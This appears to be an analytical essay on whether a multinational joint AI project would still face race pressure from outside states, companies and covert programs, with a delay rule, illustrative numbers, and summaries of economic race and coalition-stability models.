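# Race pressure on a joint AI project from states, companies and covert programs outside it

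## Joint AI projects and the promise to end racing

A joint AI project is an organization in which several states together develop frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Today companies build these models, with the leading ones in the United States and their closest foreign competitors in China. Since 2023 a number of researchers have proposed that governments merge the most advanced part of this work into one body, much as European states pooled their particle physics at CERN. Their reasons include better security against theft and a fairer division of the benefits. They also expect a merger to reduce the pressure to rush, because a developer with no rival can take more time over safety.

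### What a frontier system takes

Developers produce a frontier system by training it. They run an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs are good. Training compute is the count of those calculations, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as much, and thinks another jump of that size possible by 2030. Such a run would occupy tens of millions of H100-equivalents and draw five gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Analysts use it to add up chips of different kinds.)

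Estimates of the cost of a leading AI training run vary. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from past growth to estimate that the leading run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the leading cluster of chips would cost over $20 billion. They warn that their method is not very reliable, and note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. Even at the lowest of these figures, a university or start-up could not afford a leading run.

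Governments can exploit the fact that few companies supply AI chips. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, controls. Large data centers are also hard to hide.

People and methods are harder to control. Abecassis and colleagues think that Meta, which had plenty of chips and data, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. Methods also keep improving. This algorithmic progress lowers the compute a developer needs for a given capability, so the same stock of chips can do more every year.

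### Why rivals may cut safety work

Safety work takes time and sometimes reduces capability. A developer may spend weeks testing a finished model before release, or may choose a design that is easier to understand but performs worse. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) calls this burden a "safety tax" and argues that competition puts developers who accept it at a disadvantage. Direct internet access and more computing power make a system more capable and easier to sell, so a developer that provides both will tend to have an advantage in the market.

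People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It now wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind faster ones.

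This testimony comes from interested parties. Large companies may gain from rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, makes this charge in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. Still, both companies accepted delays while rivals were close behind. Racing evidently puts cautious developers at a greater disadvantage without making caution impossible, and a joint project would have to reduce that disadvantage.

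### Exclusive and non-exclusive projects

The members of an exclusive project run one laboratory and forbid frontier development everywhere else. MAGIC is the clearest example. (The "AGI" in its name stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but is often defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to hold a world monopoly on training runs above a set amount of compute. They suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4.

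Any state could join the project. The United States and China might champion it together with a first group of supporters. All members would share the benefits, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. Companies in member states could no longer train large general models, but they could keep narrow ones, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. Cloud providers would enforce the limit by refusing larger training runs, and governments would check one another's enforcement. In arms control, such checking is called verification, which means making sure that the parties do what they declared and hide nothing that matters.

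States that refuse to sign are harder to deal with, since a treaty binds only its parties. Hausenloy and colleagues propose using export controls to limit these states' access to AI chips, the designs for those chips and the equipment that makes them.

The design depends heavily on the ban. MAGIC would begin with models no stronger than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. A laboratory can work like that only if nobody overtakes it in the meantime, and a rival might not need new ideas to do so. Hausenloy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the safer designs they have in mind cannot compete with ordinary "black box" models that get more compute. They also acknowledge that algorithmic progress may undermine a limit set in FLOP, so they would lower the limit over time. They do not address whether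 states would ever agree to such a regime.

Belfield's project would have a narrower membership and less control over the rest of the world. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in partnership with companies, starting with a pilot and gradually increasing investment. Later they would bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last, so the project's strongest foreign competitors would probably be outside it for most of its early stages.

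Belfield would influence outsiders by controlling their access to chips. He pairs the joint project with an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would monitor how states regulate frontier AI, and with a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar states without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. An outsider that accepts oversight could therefore still buy these chips, while one that can make its own would not need to import them. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made the giant data center unnecessary.

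In a November 2025 memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a project that is non-exclusive from the start. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and infrastructure but without the scale to sustain frontier development alone. The United States and China would stay outside, free to build whatever they like. The main worry is dependence rather than racing. A supplier can cut off a country that relies on American or Chinese systems, but a country that does without them may fall behind.

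The bridge powers would start from a long way back. The memo's count for October 2025, which draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents and China 231,000. The G7 countries other than the United States have 79,000 between them. Abecassis and colleagues do not propose to match American spending. They want the partnership to pool its machines, make well-chosen research bets and call researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, they find, 87 come from or work in countries other than the two giants. (That is a generous way to count, since it includes emigrants now working in the United States.)

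In this design, members would depend on American processors, as the memo acknowledges, so Washington could slow the partnership, which would have no way to slow Washington in return. The partnership would also do little to reduce racing, because it would add another competitor near the frontier. The memo describes a hoped-for "race-to-the-top" in which other developers copy the partnership's responsible practices to attract scarce researchers. The closest arrangement so far shares only hardware, with no common frontier model. Canada has joined Europe's network of shared supercomputers, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, and Canadian researchers and businesses may now apply for time on machines such as JUPITER in Germany.

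### Inspection without a merger

Governments could also try to relieve the pressure while leaving the developers separate. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes this approach. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040, above all to avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capability rises very quickly.

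Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario speaking only for himself, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones. They move nearly all of them (the scenario assumes that 1.5 percent stay hidden) into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend roughly ten years using systems at that level to work on making stronger ones safe.

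Other countries join as observers without a real vote. They follow the rules and receive data centers, access to the models and a share of the new wealth. The contributor considers this a nice gesture, not a necessity, "because no other country really has the ability to do much with AI". The bridge-power memo is based on the opposite view.

Even if both superpowers join Plan A, they have limited time to benefit from it. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A cheater might make progress with hidden chips. Better chips and algorithms might also eventually make dangerous training possible on a university's hardware, and nobody could police it then. The contributor therefore wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

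### When a merger would end the race

As of early December 2026, no joint project of any of these kinds exists, though some laboratory heads and many employees have called for a slower pace. In September, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but the experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect these to lead to technological cooperation or comprehensive governance. On November 19, President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

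If governments founded a joint AI project, its members would have little reason to race one another at the frontier, since they would own the same models and work to the same schedule. But the project as a whole might still have to hurry if any state, company or group outside its control kept developing advanced AI, so on this view consolidation ends racing only if they all stop.

This condition is hard to meet, because an excluded state can build openly and a member can sign the agreement while running a covert program, meaning AI development it hides from the other members. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had roughly 130,000 workers, as proof that a laboratory can keep its secrets, but it is equally good evidence that a government can try to hide a very large program.

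Outsiders can also build on existing work. Some developers release open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. An outsider might steal the project's methods or use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the project's models to copy their abilities.

The condition is also a little too strict, because an outsider that has no chance of catching up gives the project no reason to hurry. The pressure depends on how soon outsiders could catch up. An outsider's catch-up time is how long it needs to reach a capability that the project already has, and the project's lead is the shortest catch-up time of any outsider. Suppose a project stops for six months of testing while everyone else continues at full speed. If its lead was three years, two and a half years remain. If its lead was eight months, only two months remain,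 and its directors will be under pressure to cut the testing short. The project's residual race pressure is the expected loss that outsiders impose on it for each further month of caution.

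## What residual race pressure is

The residual race pressure for a month of caution is the chance that an outsider will use the month to reach the capability the project is holding back, multiplied by how much worse that would be than the project going ahead at once. Two projects with equally close rivals can therefore face very different pressure if one rival is reckless and the other careful.

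A joint project will also have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with outsiders. To pick them out, imagine that all development outside the project stopped tomorrow. Rivalry among the members would continue. Two member states might each push an unfinished design because the winner will host the next data center. (A member's covert program is a different matter, and counts as an outsider.)

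Impatience would continue too, since even a project with no competitor gives up revenue, and perhaps new medicines, while it waits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the standpoint of people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI (2026), if the initial risk is low, he would launch as soon as possible, or after a couple of months if safety research were moving exceptionally fast. This impatience is not part of race pressure, because people would be dying of disease and old age even if a laboratory had no competitors.

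Fear of misuse is harder to separate from race pressure, because it does concern outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists large cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the harms malicious actors might attempt with AI. But a criminal group that already has a capable open-weight model will do the same damage whether the project launches in March or in June. The threat from such a group is a reason for better defenses. It becomes race pressure only where an earlier launch would prevent the harm, for instance because the project's system would find and repair software flaws before the group could exploit them.

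### When another month of delay pays

A simple rule, not taken from published work, illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. Let R(t) be the risk of catastrophe if the project goes ahead after a delay of t months. Let h(t) be the chance per month that an outsider finishes first, and D the expected loss if one does, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 1. D includes both the catastrophe an outsider might cause by accident and the harm it might do with a working system. If an outsider has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its success would be a third as bad as a catastrophe, then D is 0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓, or 0.6.

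If the project goes ahead now, its expected loss is R. If it waits a little, there is a small chance that an outsider arrives first and the loss is D. Otherwise the project goes ahead later, at a lower risk. Comparing the two, delay pays while

−R′(t) > h(t) · (D − R(t)).

The left side is how fast delay reduces the risk, and the right side is the residual race pressure. The right side contains D − R rather than D because a project that loses the race does not also run its own risk.

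If a project's risk, R, is 20 percent and falling by 1 percentage point a month, and D is 0.6, then D − R is 0.4. When h is 2 percent a month, waiting a month adds 0.8 points of risk and removes 1, so it reduces the total. When h is 4 percent, waiting adds 1.6 points and increases the total. The two effects are equal when h is 2.5 percent.

The pressure rises as the project becomes safer, because the project then has more to lose if a rival overtakes it. With h steady at 2 percent and the project's own risk, R, still falling by a point a month, the risk added by waiting another month reaches 1 point after ten months, when R is 10 percent. The project would launch then and accept that chance of catastrophe, even though it would have kept working if it had no outside rivals.

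Pressure from several outsiders adds up. If ten outsiders each had a 0.3 percent chance per month of arriving first, the project would lose about 1.2 points a month at the start, with the same D. Together they would make the project hurry, even though none of them looks very threatening alone.

The rule takes into account only the next moment of delay, so it can be misleading when safety work reduces risk in jumps. Suppose five months of work achieve nothing and the sixth cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, with h at 2 percent. The first month looks like a waste. Over all six months, though, the chance of being overtaken is about 11 percent and the expected loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.20 for going ahead now.

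R is also not guaranteed to fall. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause reduces risk only if it removes more future danger than the project incurs while waiting. A project that already runs powerful models it does not fully control is exposed to danger every month. If its safety research has also stalled, it gains nothing by delaying, whether or not it has outside competitors.

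### The argument and its premises

The claim that a merger leaves some race pressure behind rests on a short argument:

1. Consolidation ends rivalry among the members.
2. Outsiders remain.
3. One of them could arrive first.
4. Its arrival would be worse than the project's own haste.
5. So pressure to hurry remains.

There is fair evidence that developers would slow down together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so," and Amodei agreed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for how much a common rule changes the willingness to delay. In its model of three racing companies, each accepts another month of delay only if this cuts cumulative hazard (the sum of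 the monthly dangers, which is not quite the same as percentage points of risk) by at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 percent is enough, and that remaining threshold is due entirely to impatience. The model includes only the three companies, so it can show only how much race pressure coordination removes among participants. A real merger might also remove less, if its members kept competing for posts, data centers or influence.

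Sources largely agree that some outsiders would remain. Belfield says that an allied project's lead would "reduce pressures to race", not that it would end them. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper on rival countries, that a government whose own laboratories are all coordinated still faces an "external constraint", the fear of falling behind a foreign rival that has not slowed down. Even a treaty among China and all the NATO states might leave some countries out. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such countries would have much less capability than the signatories, though not a negligible amount.

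Whether a rival could arrive first depends partly on the project itself. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a leader's speed often helps its followers, because they copy what it has shown to be possible. If so, when a project hurries to stay ahead at one step, its rivals may be closer at the next, and the rule above, which treats h as given, somewhat overstates the benefit of hurrying.

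People disagree most about whether an outsider's arrival would be worse than haste. American officials often assume it would be. Arbel and Tokson quote the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wants the military to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the terms used here, he believes D is well above R. Anthropic likewise holds that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, though as an American developer it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

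Arbel and Tokson reply that AI competition has no finish line. New weapons have usually spread to every state able to build them, so being first brings a temporary advantage, which a country could make permanent only by conquering or disabling its rival. They allow that superintelligence might bring enormous strategic advantages, but say that deploying it before anyone can reliably control it would be extraordinarily reckless. Their argument is strongest for ordinary improvements, since a project that holds back a slightly better coding model for three months has little to fear from a rival that releases one. It is weaker for a system that could take over AI research itself, where a few months might grow into a lasting lead. They doubt that the lead would last, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would still be scarce, but nobody has yet been able to test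 this. D therefore has to be estimated separately for each capability.

The comparison with haste also assumes that going first protects the project from whoever comes second. In his main case, Gan explicitly assumes that the first arrival ends the danger from both countries, for example through some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, R has to include the harm a latecomer would still do, and the project has much less reason to race. Suppose the project's own launch carries a 20 percent risk and, if that goes well, an outsider arriving later still brings an expected loss of 0.4. R is then 0.52. With D still at 0.6 and h at 4 percent, the pressure falls from 1.6 points a month to about 0.3. Another month of safety work still saves 0.6 points, so waiting is the better choice.

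### Three kinds of outsider

The first case is an outsider ten years behind. Even if it is building as fast as it can, with thousands of engineers, the project can spend a year or two on safety with almost no risk of being overtaken. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the estimate is badly wrong and the outsider will arrive within a year, h is still only about 0.4 percent a month. With the earlier values of R and D, the pressure is less than 0.2 points a month, far below the 1 point that waiting saves. The outsider would begin to matter only if the project's caution lasted about a decade, or if leaks shortened the outsider's delay.

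An outsider a few months behind is the case that most people have in mind when they speak of a race. Suppose the directors are sure that it will arrive in the third, fourth, fifth or sixth month from now, and think each equally likely. The first two months are free, and the risk falls from 20 to 18 percent. In the third month h jumps to 25 percent and the pressure to more than 10 points, so the project should launch before that month begins. A close rival thus leaves some room for caution, but the room ends suddenly. Directors who misjudge the date by a month or two could lose far more than they gained by waiting, and cautious people might launch immediately for that reason. (The same reasoning applies if the rival does not exist and they only believe that it does.)

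The last outsider is just as close as the project and at least as careful, so D is no greater than R. If D is 0.15 and R is 0.20, the right side of the rule is negative. Being overtaken would slightly improve the outcome, and any safety gain justifies waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) calls the motive missing here the "saviour premium", the extra incentive to go first that comes from believing one's rival is less safe. It equals the loss from ruin multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success, so it is zero when those chances are equal.

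This result depends on whose losses D counts. In Tan's model, whoever finishes second gets almost nothing, even if the winner's system works perfectly, so a self-interested player hurries even without a saviour premium. The members of a joint project might feel the same about losing to a careful but unfriendly state. If they considered its success 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe, their D would be about 0.4 (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3), and at h = 4 percent the pressure would be back to 0.8 points a month, even though humanity as a whole might have no reason to want that race.

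Directors may also underestimate how careful their rivals are. Tan notes that Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each justified moving fast on the grounds that their own company would handle the technology more safely than others. They cannot all be right, and the leaders of a joint project would be tempted to reason the same way.

### How much outside development has to stop

The condition that nobody outside the project keeps building AI is too strict, even when applied only to close rivals, because a careful rival gives the project no good safety reason to hurry.

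In another way the condition is too weak, because an outsider that isn't building anything now may start later. Finke imagines that a state far behind a treaty's signatories acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months. He therefore suggests that signatories be allowed to withdraw at four months' notice, so that they have time to stay ahead.

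A version of the claim that holds in these cases is that consolidation ends race pressure for a given period of caution if no outsider could reach the withheld capability within that period, or if any that could would do no more harm by getting there first than the project would by going ahead. If some pressure remains, the project loses something by waiting, but it should still wait as long as the pressure is smaller than the monthly fall in risk. It can also keep advancing during this time. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken, so it can slow down a good deal without losing its lead.

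How much outside competitors matter depends largely on how long caution has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. That is enough time for a project that needs six months of testing. But they want a halt that could last for decades, because they think making superintelligence safe may take that long. A country that is now far behind could catch up in that time, so they insist that a halt "must extend to all countries".

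## What models of races say about a leader and its followers

Outsiders respond to what the project does. They may cut their own safety work to catch up, or give up if catching up looks hopeless. The delay rule leaves this out because it treats the chance that an outsider arrives first as fixed. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races for more than forty years, starting with firms competing for patents. Their models differ on how much of a threat followers pose to a leader, largely because they are based on different assumptions about luck and about what rivals can see.

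### How the gap limits the leader's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

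A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it could then expect about s − Δ. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without provoking a challenge, so it chooses

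s = Δ/e,

or complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

In an example of a merger with invented numbers, five developers start with capabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.8. The leader's gap over the next developer is 0.05, so its safety level is about 0.06 and the risk of disaster is 94 percent. If the top three merge into a joint project with a capability of 0.9, the gap grows to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 percent. If pooling their talent also raises the project's capability to 1.1, the risk falls to 25 percent.

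But if the leader merges with everyone except the runner-up and pooling adds nothing to its capability, the gap is still 0.05 and the risk is still 94 percent, even though four of the five developers have joined. By this reasoning, an allied project like Belfield's would gain from absorbing American companies that are close behind one another, but its caution would then depend on its lead over China.

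Better relations can improve the leader's safety as much as a larger gap can. In the example with a gap of 0.4, reducing enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 lets the leader be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before chance has set the teams' capabilities. For e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
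|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lower with fewer teams, which supports consolidation. These figures probably understate the benefit of a merger, because the formulas treat a merged team as no more capable than any other. However, extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

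The table also shows that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader becomes reckless if the runner-up is close. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite when enmity is low and skill matters little, so their model does not support secrecy in every case.

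### Adding luck

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that assumption, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race if two teams are nearly level, and a weak third team has no effect on the leader. Under the delay rule, however, several weak outsiders could together pose a serious threat.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cover the ground between these cases. They keep most of the earlier model but limit it to two states and let luck affect the result. A state whose score is higher by g wins with probability

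1 / (1 + exp(−m·g)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20. In the limit of infinite m, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

Risk usually rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, it reduced risk. A state that can see it is far behind has little reason to gamble, and two states that can see they are level gain less from cutting corners when luck plays a large part.

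Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending and gave safety less weight. The example is suggestive, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which would have increased enmity regardless of progress in the physics.

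AI development probably includes both predictable races and lotteries. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Training a larger version of a known design fits that description. Searching for a new design that is provably safe, as MAGIC would, is closer to a lottery. A joint project could therefore be in a lottery while outsiders make predictable progress, because they only have to scale up what already works.

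In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests are dangerous, and find that the risk goes up. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its safety depends partly on the other's choices, and the loser is often the weaker and less careful of the two. This kind of race fits AI better, because an outsider that finishes a month behind the project may have spent years running dangerous experiments.

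### When a follower gives up

Every team in these models races to the end. In practice research costs money, and a follower might decide that continuing is not worth the expense. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny head start can make the follower quit.

One model of a patent race has two firms whose chance of making a discovery rises with experience. The patent would repay one firm's research but not the research of two firms competing until the end. One firm starts slightly earlier, and neither can work faster than the other, so the early starter always has more experience as long as it keeps going.

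The argument works backward from late in the race. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival, and from then on it will never quit. The follower has less experience and would lose money by continuing, so it will have to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even if luck would have given it almost as good a chance of winning as the leader. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, in which the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

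The follower quits only because it expects the leader to carry on. If AI worked like this, a joint project with a small lead could not take its time and still count on outsiders to quit. If a project with a six-month lead announced a year-long pause, an outsider who believed the announcement would have a good reason to stay in the race.

The race also resumes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways this might happen. If research has stages, a firm with less experience may get lucky, complete the preliminary invention first and become the favorite. A follower may also catch up unseen if rivals are slow to learn about each other's progress.

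In their model of slow information, a firm can do nothing, advance one step or advance two steps in each period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither firm sees the other's move until the period is over. If the follower is two or more steps behind, it drops out and the leader continues one step at a time. If the follower is only one step behind and the finish is not too far away, it sometimes advances two steps and sometimes drops out. The leader cannot tell which it will do, so it sometimes advances two steps as well.

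A step is the distance a firm covers in one period at the cheaper pace, so the lead that ends the race is about twice the delay in information. A joint project that learned of an outsider's progress within a month would need a two-month lead to discourage the outsider, and a project that learned after six months would need a one-year lead. These figures are only illustrative, since an AI developer might be able to more than double its speed, but they show that good monitoring can partly replace a long lead.

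The assumption that fits AI least well is that two competitors cannot both profit from the race. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if both can, no head start will drive either of them out. AI companies can sell the models they build along the way, including models that are not quite the best. A government that fears dependence on foreign systems may also be willing to fund a project that finishes second, as the bridge powers would. American companies a few months behind the leader have not dropped out. The theory of preemption may apply better to a final contest for one decisive system, where second place is worth very little.

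A later model, from Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), seems closer to what AI developers do now. It includes both luck and rivals who react to each other during the race. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both make more effort as the gap narrows. A joint project could then expect the race to slow gradually as its lead grows, with no point at which outsiders suddenly give up.

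### When a follower gambles

A follower that is too far behind to win by ordinary work may still be close enough to win by taking risks. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), competitors can make steady progress or try risky moves with uncertain effects on their progress. The follower drops out once the leader is far ahead, but before that it gambles to catch up, no matter how low the return. If the return is moderate, the leader sometimes gambles too. A project whose lead is growing may therefore pass through a dangerous period before its rivals give up.

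The gambles in Liu's model affect the competitors' progress, whereas a failed gamble with advanced AI could harm everyone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this kind of shared risk in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They find that a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up with the leader before using a risky technology. A very hostile follower that is fairly close behind uses the technology early, and the shared danger falls if that follower catches up.

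A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. On the same scale as before, with enmity of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.2 to an outsider that expects the project to succeed safely if nobody interferes. If the outsider deploys an unfinished system now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens and the project wins. Deploying is worth 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.3, which is more than waiting, so the outsider deploys.

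A less capable outsider, with a 5 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster as in the original gamble, would rather wait, because gambling is worth only 0.18 to it. A less hostile outsider would also rather wait, because at an enmity of 0.5 waiting is worth 0.5 and the original gamble is worth 0.45.

If the hostile outsider catches up, it has an even chance of winning by waiting until its system is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.6 and the same gamble is worth 0.5, so it no longer has a reason to gamble.

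By the same arithmetic, sharing safety knowledge can backfire. Suppose the project gives the less hostile outsider a method that cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 15 percent. The gamble is now worth 0.525, slightly more than waiting, so the outsider deploys a system it would otherwise have held back, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 15 percent. Giving the same method to the very hostile outsider, which was going to gamble anyway, would cut the risk from 30 to 15 percent.

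Stafford and colleagues call this response risk compensation. Because of it, a project should be more wary of sharing a partial safety advance with a cautious outsider than with a reckless one. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a different exchange, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower agrees to stay away from the risky technology.

These results apply to AI only if a rushed system has some chance of winning outright, which is more plausible for a system that could automate AI research than for an ordinary product. The outsider also has to take the danger seriously. If it thinks a disaster is very unlikely, it will deploy early even if it is not very hostile, and safety advice will not change its decision much.

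### Why a state might stay outside

The race models assume a fixed set of competitors, so they cannot explain why a state would refuse to join a project that makes everyone safer. Economists who study cartels and treaties test whether a coalition is internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining.

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues applied these tests to price cartels in 1983. A cartel keeps prices high by restricting what its members sell, and a firm outside it can sell as much as it likes at the higher price. Scott Barrett used the same approach for environmental treaties in 1994 and concluded that a treaty that has to enforce itself can attract many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve separately.

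A simple example of this kind has ten identical states and replaces clean air with caution. Each unit of caution a state takes is worth 1 to every state, and a state that takes q units loses q²/2. Acting alone, each state takes one unit and ends up with 9.5. If all ten cooperate, each counts the benefit to all of them, so it takes ten units and ends up with 50.

But a state that leaves the coalition of ten does even better. It takes one unit while the other nine take nine each, and it ends up with 81.5. The coalition shrinks until three members are left. Each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving. Each outsider gets 15.5 and would get only 14 by joining. The result passes both tests, although everyone would be much better off if all ten cooperated.

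The example depends on outsiders getting the full benefit of the members' caution. That is partly true of AI, since everyone benefits when the project avoids a disaster. But a joint project can keep its models, and perhaps advanced chips, for its members, which makes joining it more attractive than joining a climate treaty. Staying out can also be more attractive, because an outsider might win the AI race, while a country outside a climate treaty only saves money. Every month the project spends on safety improves the outsider's chances, so the members' caution can become a reason to stay out.

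Assuming ten identical states may also make cooperation look harder than it is now. If only two or three states can build frontier systems, a coalition of three could include all of them. If the cost of catching up fell enough for ten states to join the race, a coalition of three would leave out most of them.

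## How algorithmic progress lowers the cost of catching up

Algorithmic progress is already lowering the cost of catching up. Training an image classifier to score 93 percent on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which would explain only a fourfold drop in cost over that period. Most of the rest presumably came from better methods.

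A joint project that holds back a capability does not stop algorithmic progress from lowering the cost of reaching it. An outsider that cannot afford to match the project today may be able to reach the project's current level a few years later with the chips it already has.

### Effective compute and catch-up time

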